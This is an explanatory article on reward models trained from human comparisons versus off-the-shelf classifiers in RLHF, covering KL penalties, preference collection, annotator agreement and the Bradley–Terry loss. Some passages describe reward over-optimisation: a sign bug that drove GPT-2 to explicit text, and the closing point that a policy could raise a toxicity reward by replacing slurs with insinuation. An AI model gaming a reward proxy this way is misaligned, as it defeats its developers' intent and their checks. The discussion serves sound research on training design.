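# Reward models trained on human comparisons versus off-the-shelf classifiers as training signals for language models

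## Two ways to score a language model's outputs during training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), given the text so far. Its developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not particularly favor continuations that are accurate, polite or cheerful. Reinforcement learning is one way to make it favor them. The model produces some text, a scoring program gives the text a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

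The scoring program can be one that already exists. For example, a company that wants less abusive output can take a classifier built to flag toxic comments and reward the language model for text with a low toxicity score. Alternatively, developers can show people several outputs, ask which is best, and train a new model to predict their answers. Training a language model against that kind of scorer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system of three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against that reward model without letting it drift too far. RLHF is the predominant method for aligning large language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It also costs more than using an existing classifier.

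### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The policy starts as an exact copy of an existing language model, written ρ.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the loop on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The program draws a prompt, an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books, and the policy samples a response that continues the story for 24 tokens. The scorer takes the prompt and response together and returns one number, the reward r(x, y), which the algorithm uses to update the policy's weights. The researchers repeated this for 2 million samples, in batches of 1,024.

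Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as the product of two quantities: the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable, and a number for how good the response was. The weights move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Implementations usually subtract an average first, so the number is positive only if the response is better than what the policy typically produces. Ziegler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy can change from one batch to the next.

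The loop works the same way wherever r comes from. Lambert allows r to come from a learned model of human preferences "or any other classification model", and a simple rule also works. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place. The loop also optimizes a wrong reward just as effectively as a right one. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same project, describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty (discussed below), so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to produce them. The researchers were asleep while it trained, and by the time they noticed, training had finished and the model was producing only sexually explicit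 text.

### Proxies and the KL penalty

Designers want readers to find a cheerful story cheerful and still want to read it, but no program computes that. The reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in, whether it comes from a model trained on human choices or from a classifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies Goodhart's law to both: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation, the paper's term for the resulting damage, means training past the point where a rising proxy score still means better outputs. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy scores well even on new prompts, but its score no longer reflects what anyone wanted.

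The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In place of the raw score r, the algorithm maximises a penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

The fraction compares how probable the response is now with how probable it was under the starting model. Suppose training has made a cheerful sentence 20 times more probable. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the sentence's reward falls by 0.3. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward models so that the starting model's outputs had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes a loss of 0.3 noticeable but not prohibitive. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the term is called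 the KL penalty. It is measured in nats.

The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text for which r is a valid guide. In the story task it also helps define the goal, because the labellers judged style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

A formula in the same paper shows how much β matters. The policy that maximises R exactly gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two continuations are equally probable under the starting model and their scores differ by one point, this policy makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.1. The ratios are the same if the one-point gap is a scoring error. For the story task, Ziegler and colleagues fixed a target distance of 10 nats and had the program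 adjust β during training to hold the policy there, instead of picking β by hand.

### Best-of-N

Developers can also use a scorer without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, they sample N responses to the same prompt, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring response. The model's weights don't change, but each answer takes N times as much generation when the model is used. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

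Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, but selecting among responses changes which ones come out, so it also has a KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues give this distance as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for best of 4 and about 5.9 for best of 1,000. Reaching the 10 nats of the story task would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt. This comparison is loose, because Gao and colleagues warn against treating equal KL distances as equal amounts of optimisation when the methods differ.

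### One goal, two scorers

In an excerpt from Ziegler and colleagues, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. One continuation opens with "Hello, can I help you?" In another, the constable smiles and waves them in, his eyes twinkling. The goal of training is to make the model write more continuations like the second.

The quicker way to score outputs is with a sentiment classifier. Ziegler and colleagues used one they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was its log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the text is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. They built the classifier themselves but did not adapt it to the fiction it scored, so it is a fair stand-in for an off-the-shelf one. Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* shows how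 little work an actual off-the-shelf classifier takes. The user downloads a finished film-review classifier, which gives "this movie was really good!!" a positive-class score of 2.56 and "this movie was really bad!!" a score of −2.73. These scores are used directly as the reward, and training takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

Off-the-shelf classifiers also learn from many human judgements. Perspective API, a toxicity detector, was trained on millions of human-labelled examples from several online platforms. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) uses it unchanged, with 1 minus the toxicity score as the reward, and notes that the classifier's training data included no outputs from the language model being trained.

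The slower method trains a reward model on human comparisons. For each excerpt, Ziegler and colleagues sampled four continuations from GPT-2 and had labellers pick the most "positive and happy" one. They then took a copy of the language model, gave it a new final layer that returns a single number, and trained it to score the chosen continuations above the others. This reward model is custom because the comparisons are specific to the task and use samples from the language model being trained. The researchers later had people compare the language models trained with the two methods. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* follows the same steps with summaries of posts, except that each labeller chooses between two candidates instead of four.

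Having people score every response during training would take far more labour than collecting the comparisons needed to train a reward model. The training loop for the story task used 2 million scores, while the largest set of human choices used to train a reward model for that task was 20,000. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also gives saving human labour as the reason for putting a model between the people and the policy. The standard reason for asking people to compare responses rather than give marks, found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, is that a person cannot attach a meaningful number to a paragraph but can say which of two is better.

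### What "off-the-shelf" covers now

In 2019, an off-the-shelf scorer was either a classifier or a formula that counts overlapping words. Developers now have two more off-the-shelf options.

One way is to use a published reward model, which someone else has already trained on human comparisons. According to Lambert, the academic literature on reward models took shape in 2024, with RewardBench as the first common benchmark, and about twenty more have followed for areas such as mathematics, images and software agents. A published model trained on chat answers reflects what other people liked in other models' answers, rather than their judgments of a specific quality such as how happy a story is.

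The other is an LLM judge, a general language model with a written instruction. Lambert reproduces an influential instruction from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The model's task is to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain its judgement briefly, and choose A, B or a tie. With the criteria changed to "which continuation is happier?", the judge can do the labellers' job. A judge can also grade a single response against a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt. If the prompt asks for five artefacts for a museum exhibit, one item on the list is whether the response names exactly five.

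An off-the-shelf model's grades can serve directly as rewards. Its verdicts on pairs of outputs often replace human labels in training a new reward model. This is a hybrid of the two approaches, because the comparisons are made for the task at hand but an existing model judges them.

| Scorer | What its scores rest on | What a high score means | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels on single texts from elsewhere | The text probably belongs to the class | Another classifier, if one exists |
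| Published reward model | Other people's comparisons of other models' outputs | Those people would probably have preferred this response | Another published model, if one exists |
| LLM judge | General training and a written instruction | The response meets the instruction, as the judge applies it | A new instruction |
| Custom reward model | Comparisons of this policy's outputs on this task | These labellers would probably prefer this response | New comparisons |

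The three off-the-shelf scorers have little in common except that the developer did not have to collect comparisons for them. The shared label can obscure their differences. A sentiment classifier's poor performance in an experiment is weak evidence that an LLM judge would also do badly.

### The claim

Recommending a custom reward model as the more robust choice implies, first, that its scores would rank ordinary outputs closer to the designers' intent than a classifier's scores would. This is plausible in the police station example, since the classifier learned "positive" from people's reviews of things they had bought. But labellers' judgements are also a proxy, so a reward model can match them closely and still miss the goal. RLHF assumes, as Lambert describes it, that judgements collected in a controlled setting mirror what later users want.

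A custom reward model's better fit does not show that it withstands more optimisation, though the recommendation also implies this. Fit describes how well it scores text that the starting model already produces. Training moves the policy towards text that the starting model rarely produced, and a scorer that ranks ordinary samples well may give its highest scores to an odd phrase that none of them contained. A custom reward model may have an advantage because developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs (on-policy data) and retrain it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their runs. It may also have a weakness because it learns from thousands of comparisons, whereas a tool like *Perspective API* is trained on millions of labels.

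Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 20,000 human comparisons cost at least $20,000, not counting any second round on the updated policy's outputs, and the same number of LLM judgements costs under $200. A custom reward model may therefore not be worth the money, even if it fits better and stays reliable for longer during training, if a cheaper scorer gives close enough results with a larger β or a shorter training run.

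## How human comparisons are collected, and how far people agree

Before collecting human comparisons for a custom reward model, developers must choose the prompts, the responses to show and the instructions for the people comparing them, usually called labellers or annotators. All of these choices affect what the model rewards.

### From prompt to label

Collecting comparisons starts with choosing prompts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169 after removing duplicates, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow. About two-thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. For general-purpose chatbots, developers can use real requests. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*,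 Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, sampling them to cover a range of topics and languages.

Language models then generate the responses. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and had two different models answer each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, older models and the people who wrote the posts. They say they had no systematic plan for the mixture.

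Instructions can be short if the goal is simple. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers on the story task to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and gave them about 50 worked examples. Summaries needed more explanation. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and warned that no fixed rule settles the trade-offs. They also had labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, because ambiguity is easy to miss once the reader knows what the summary was meant to say.

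The instructions given to annotators can affect what a reward model learns to favour. Wang and colleagues told their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgements picked the right answer in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect that the attention to style lowered the score.

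Recruitment has become more selective. Ziegler and colleagues used freelancers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A few trusted labellers first produced questions with agreed answers, and Scale mixed these in with the real questions to identify freelancers who did badly. Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers, who could ask questions in a shared chat room or on video calls. The researchers gave recruits paid training, explained some of their own choices, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Annotators could search the web but not use language models.

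Researchers keep checking labellers' work after training them. In the Reddit project, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. The researchers tracked how often labellers preferred one source to the other, to see whether standards were shifting, and the rate stayed roughly constant.

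### Comparisons instead of ratings

Ziegler and colleagues originally asked labellers to rate each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but these ratings were hard to use. Good labellers often ranked outputs similarly but used different parts of the scale. Many scores clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could get past the quality filter by giving those numbers every time. As the policy changed during training, labellers also adjusted to the new standard of output, so the meaning of a given score drifted.

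People can compare answers without sharing a rating scale, and in tests on synthetic tasks Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as absolute scores. But a comparison doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that it only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

Projects differ in how much they ask of labellers at once. A choice between two responses gives one pairwise comparison. When labellers pick the best of four, as in the story task, they read the prompt once and give three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others. The order of the other three remains unknown. A full ranking of four gives all six comparisons. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses gives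 36 comparisons, but they are not independent, because a labeller who misreads one response can get all eight comparisons involving it wrong.

Graded preferences record how much better the winner is. HelpSteer3 annotators chose among six grades, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better, or marked neither response as valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Grades have some of the same problems as ratings. Scores from annotators hired through Scale AI clustered around a clear "better" for either response, while those from a second company, Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues think Scale may have trained its workers to give firmer judgments, though the prompts given to Translated may also have been easier. Some developers avoid relying on the grades by reducing them to a win or loss before training the reward model.

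### Offline, online and batched collection

On-policy data helps the reward model keep up as the policy changes. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly refers to data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use it more loosely to mean outputs from the current family of models.

Ziegler and colleagues compared two schedules for collecting labels. In the offline version, labellers judged only the starting model's outputs, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, labellers kept judging the current policy's outputs while it trained, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers had to provide three-quarters of the labels due during training by the halfway point.

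Online collection made no difference on the story task. Judges split 50–50 between the two policies on happiness and 48–52 on a second task, vivid description. For summaries, judges preferred the online policy's output on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. These figures come from the results table; the main text gives 71% for Reddit. Neither Reddit figure is very reliable, because results varied a lot between training runs. In the same table, judges preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 on 60% of Reddit posts.

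Online collection was also difficult to run because labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all had to work at the same time, and a bug in one broke the others. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting comparisons in batches, training the reward model and then the policy against it before collecting the next batch from the new policy.

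Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, but most of their data did not come from their latest policies. Of the roughly 64,800 comparisons used to train their final reward models, about 14,700 included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest included only summaries written by humans, generated by supervised models or selected by best-of-N sampling.

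Companies that buy human preferences also work in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Buyers use the first weeks for calibration and expect to discard more of the early data. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, which would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at one to ten dollars each, before discards. A buyer who isn't ready to train on each delivery may end up paying for judgements of a model it no longer trusts.

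Recent work suggests that choosing comparisons better could reduce the cost of collecting them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared offline, periodic and online collection using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The periodic version retrained everything after every 25,600 choices, and the online version updated after every 64. Earlier online methods tended to improve and then collapse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

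Their best method also selected which pairs of responses to show. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every pair, and the program chose the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." make a useless pair, while "positive" and "Neutral" make an informative one. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the performance of offline training on 200,000.

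However, a larger reward model supplied the choices in place of people, and the same model was used to judge the results. Its scoring function stayed fixed, so the experiment left out the drift and quality problems that made online collection so difficult for Ziegler and colleagues. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation.

*AERO* (2026) describes another way to collect fewer labels. When several reward models rank a pair the same way, that ranking becomes the label, and only the pairs they rank differently go to an outside judge. The policy is trained on both kinds of label, but the reward models are trained only on the outside judge's, because training on their own labels would gradually corrupt them.

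### How often people agree

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each. Two of the paper's authors also answered 100 of these questions from each of two tasks. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries, excluding cases where either person had no preference.

| Task | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
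| Happiest of four continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | 38% | 44% | 62% | 25% |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | 46% | 38% | 61% | 25% |
| Better of two summaries, both from one supervised model (Stiennon and colleagues) | – | 77% | 73% | 50% |
| Better of two summaries, all training data (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% | 73% | – | 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing is right twice as often with two options as with four. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 38% between labellers in the story task becomes 0.17, the 62% between authors becomes 0.49, and the 77% in the Reddit project becomes 0.54. Closely supervised labellers in 2020 agreed with researchers about as well as researchers had agreed with each other in 2019, although the tasks and the treatment of ties differed.

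In the 2019 summary task run by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which suggests that the labellers shared a standard the researchers didn't. The researchers suspect that some labellers were mainly checking whether a summary copied the original, which is quick to do and a decent guide to accuracy. A reward model could learn the same shortcut. High agreement between labellers therefore does not prove that they are judging the right thing. People can also share a weakness for answers that merely sound convincing.

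Agreement depends on how similar the options are. In the Reddit project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers, choosing between two summaries from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs. This is a problem for on-policy collection, which produces many of the difficult pairs. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

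HelpSteer3 reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering out much of the disagreement. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often two annotators would agree on a new pair. Kappa is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

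In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between individual labels before this kind of filtering. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3 in which annotators rated each response separately, and 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair. The tasks and scales differ, so filtering does not explain the whole gap, but the kappa of 0.89 after filtering should not be used to estimate how much annotators agreed before it.

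Disagreement between people also makes it harder to check preference datasets automatically. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an existing reward model over five open preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by other means. In four of them, the model scored the response labelled as better above the other in only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers treat many of the mismatches as faulty data. Some probably are, but two careful people also disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and the reward model makes mistakes too.

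### Why people disagree

Developers can reduce disagreement that comes from random error by averaging more labels, but if people want different things, the average reflects the most common preference and hides the others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

Much of the disagreement between annotators looks systematic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, and found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these disagreements into ten categories of cause, allowing more than one per pair. Response length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a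 gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators reasonably differed over which was better. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

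Taste may matter less in comparing summaries than in comparing chatbot answers. When researchers on the Reddit project discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from overlooked details or unsettled criteria. Discussion can resolve these, but it is less likely to resolve a disagreement about whether a chatbot should give long answers.

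*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooled labels are misleading when both answers are acceptable, because training still turns one of them into the target. But keeping every conflicting label can also cause problems. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of published reward models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. The team found that writing down what each preference was about helped avoid such conflicts. This supports separating different preferences before training more than it supports deleting the minority ones.

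Some labels may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot replies, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of such cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of ratings for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points.

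Averaging would not necessarily cancel these inconsistencies, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also tended to see less harm. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The case against comparisons is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both datasets use scores out of 100, much like the ratings that Ziegler and colleagues abandoned. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs can be more direct, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. In the Reddit project, leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not help.

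### Whose preferences the data records

When people disagree about values, the choice of labellers partly determines the result. Stiennon and colleagues published a survey of 21 of their labellers: 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. Developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis by Chalkidis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

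A more representative group of labellers helps little if the responses they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify which values the answers expressed. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

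Some users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, but if the model offers only secular replies, their choices can't reveal that preference. When researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, on average across models. Asking a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%. This request also helped every training method they tested learn preferences for each of the values studied, and it worked better with one model than ordinary sampling did with all 21.

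Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can study disagreement directly. *PLURAL* (2026), another dataset covering several countries, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

Open human preference data is still scarce compared with what companies hold privately. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for models, and HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 pairs. Its licence allows commercial use, so a team can train a reward model on human judgements without hiring annotators. But the responses come from models that were popular in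 August 2024, not from the model the team is training.

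## How comparisons become a reward model

A comparison records which of two responses a person preferred, but training requires a score for each individual response. Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its classic use is ranking sports teams from their match results.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a hidden strength pᵢ, which must be positive. The chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength, pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three matches out of four. It is easier to work with scores that can take any value, so Lambert writes each strength as e to the power of a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength then gives:

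P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a gap of zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

With language models, the items are responses to the same prompt, and the reward model supplies the scores. Suppose it gives one response 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 0.82. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises the average of the following quantity, the loss, over all the comparisons:

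loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the labeller preferred the first response, and 1.70 if the labeller preferred the second. A model that scored the two equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Less expected labels also produce larger corrections. The slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so the unexpected label corrects the gap about four and a half times as strongly as the expected one.

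*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends the Bradley–Terry model for its simple loss but warns that the model doesn't capture every reason why preferences vary. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits their preferences, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores then depend on which responses the developers sampled. The loss is still standard, and *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, uses it.

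When labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share who prefer each response. If 72 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the best prediction for A is 0.72, which requires a gap of 0.94 between the two responses' rewards. A larger gap would raise the loss on the 28 dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 72. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. If everyone prefers the version of a paragraph without a typo, the data supports a very large gap even though the improvement is trivial.

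Some developers have tried to make the loss reflect how strongly one response was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores before applying σ. In Lambert's example, a preferred response graded 5 and a rejected one graded 2 have a margin of 3. If the reward model scored them 2.0 and 0.5, the loss would be 1.70 even though the scores are in the right order, and training would keep pushing them apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains from it at larger scale.

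### The network that produces the score

Public chatbot leaderboards can estimate each model's strength directly because each model appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a leaderboard with 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, and the responses that need scores during the language model's training appear in none. The reward model therefore has to predict each response's score from its text.

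To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and remove the layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities. They replace it with a linear layer, which multiplies the internal state at the last token by a set of weights and adds the results to give one number. Tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough to train the reward model because the rest of the network already represents a great deal about language.

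Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and set the new layer's weights at random. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on held-out comparisons. They needed several seeds because the order of the data and the new layer's starting weights both affected the result, so two teams could train on identical comparisons and get noticeably different reward models.

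Reward models can be much smaller than the policies they score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion. The smaller size saved computing power, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

Most developers train on the comparisons for only one pass (epoch), since further passes tend to make the model memorise them. Rankings can cause the same problem within a single pass, because each response appears in several comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled the comparisons into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted before the pass ended. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging their losses. Each response then goes through the model only once per pass, and prompts with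 longer rankings don't dominate training.

Another option is to use the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of nine responses as a series of choices: the best of the nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert names the Starling models as a well-known early use, but none of these variations has become accepted best practice.

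The InstructGPT project also tested whether a reward model had learned only the preferences of the labellers who trained it. The researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices and 72.4% of the training groups' choices. Pairs of training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the models did nearly as well as another labeller would have. A model that always predicted the majority's choice could do somewhat better than a single labeller. The test used responses from the same project, so it provides little evidence of how well the models would judge the unfamiliar text that a policy might produce later in training.

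### Scores without a zero point

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked example gives 102.0 and 100.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. The same holds if the model adds a different constant for every prompt, c(x), because the constant cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The comparisons therefore can't determine c(x). A poem that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 0.5, and both may be bad.

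Developers often shift a reward model's scores after training to set a convenient zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with example answers written by labellers. A positive score then loosely means "better than a typical human answer". But the same shift applies to every prompt, so any differences between prompts remain.

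These differences do little harm in the training loop. The best policy under a KL penalty divides probability among the responses to one prompt, so adding a constant to all of their scores has no effect. Best-of-N also compares only responses to the same prompt. Comparing scores across prompts does cause problems. For instance, a developer who discards every training example with a score below zero may throw away good answers to one kind of question and keep poor answers to another.

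### What a classifier's score measures

A classifier can have almost the same architecture as a reward model, with a linear layer that produces a number and a σ that turns it into a probability. But the classifier's probability is the chance that a single text belongs to a class. If a toxicity classifier works as intended, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more toxic. A mild but unmistakable insult could score 0.95, and a veiled threat 0.4.

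Even a classifier's certainty can be hard to interpret. The documentation for Perspective API, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, describes its score as the likelihood that a reader would see a comment as having a given attribute, such as toxicity. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues review 241 papers that use or study the tool and reject that interpretation, arguing that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement between annotators.

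One reason is that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of being toxic in that dataset. In a collection where only one text in 20 is toxic, a text with the same score would have about an 11% chance. A policy that rarely writes anything abusive produces text more like the second collection.

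People's ratings also differ from Perspective's scores. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The share of toxic comments rose with the Perspective score but never passed half, even at the top of the scale. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it harmless.

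Certainty and severity often go together because blatant abuse is easier to recognise, so a reward of 1 minus toxicity will often favour the milder of two texts. This reward is least reliable when abuse doesn't use the usual vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. A policy could therefore raise its reward by replacing slurs with insinuation.

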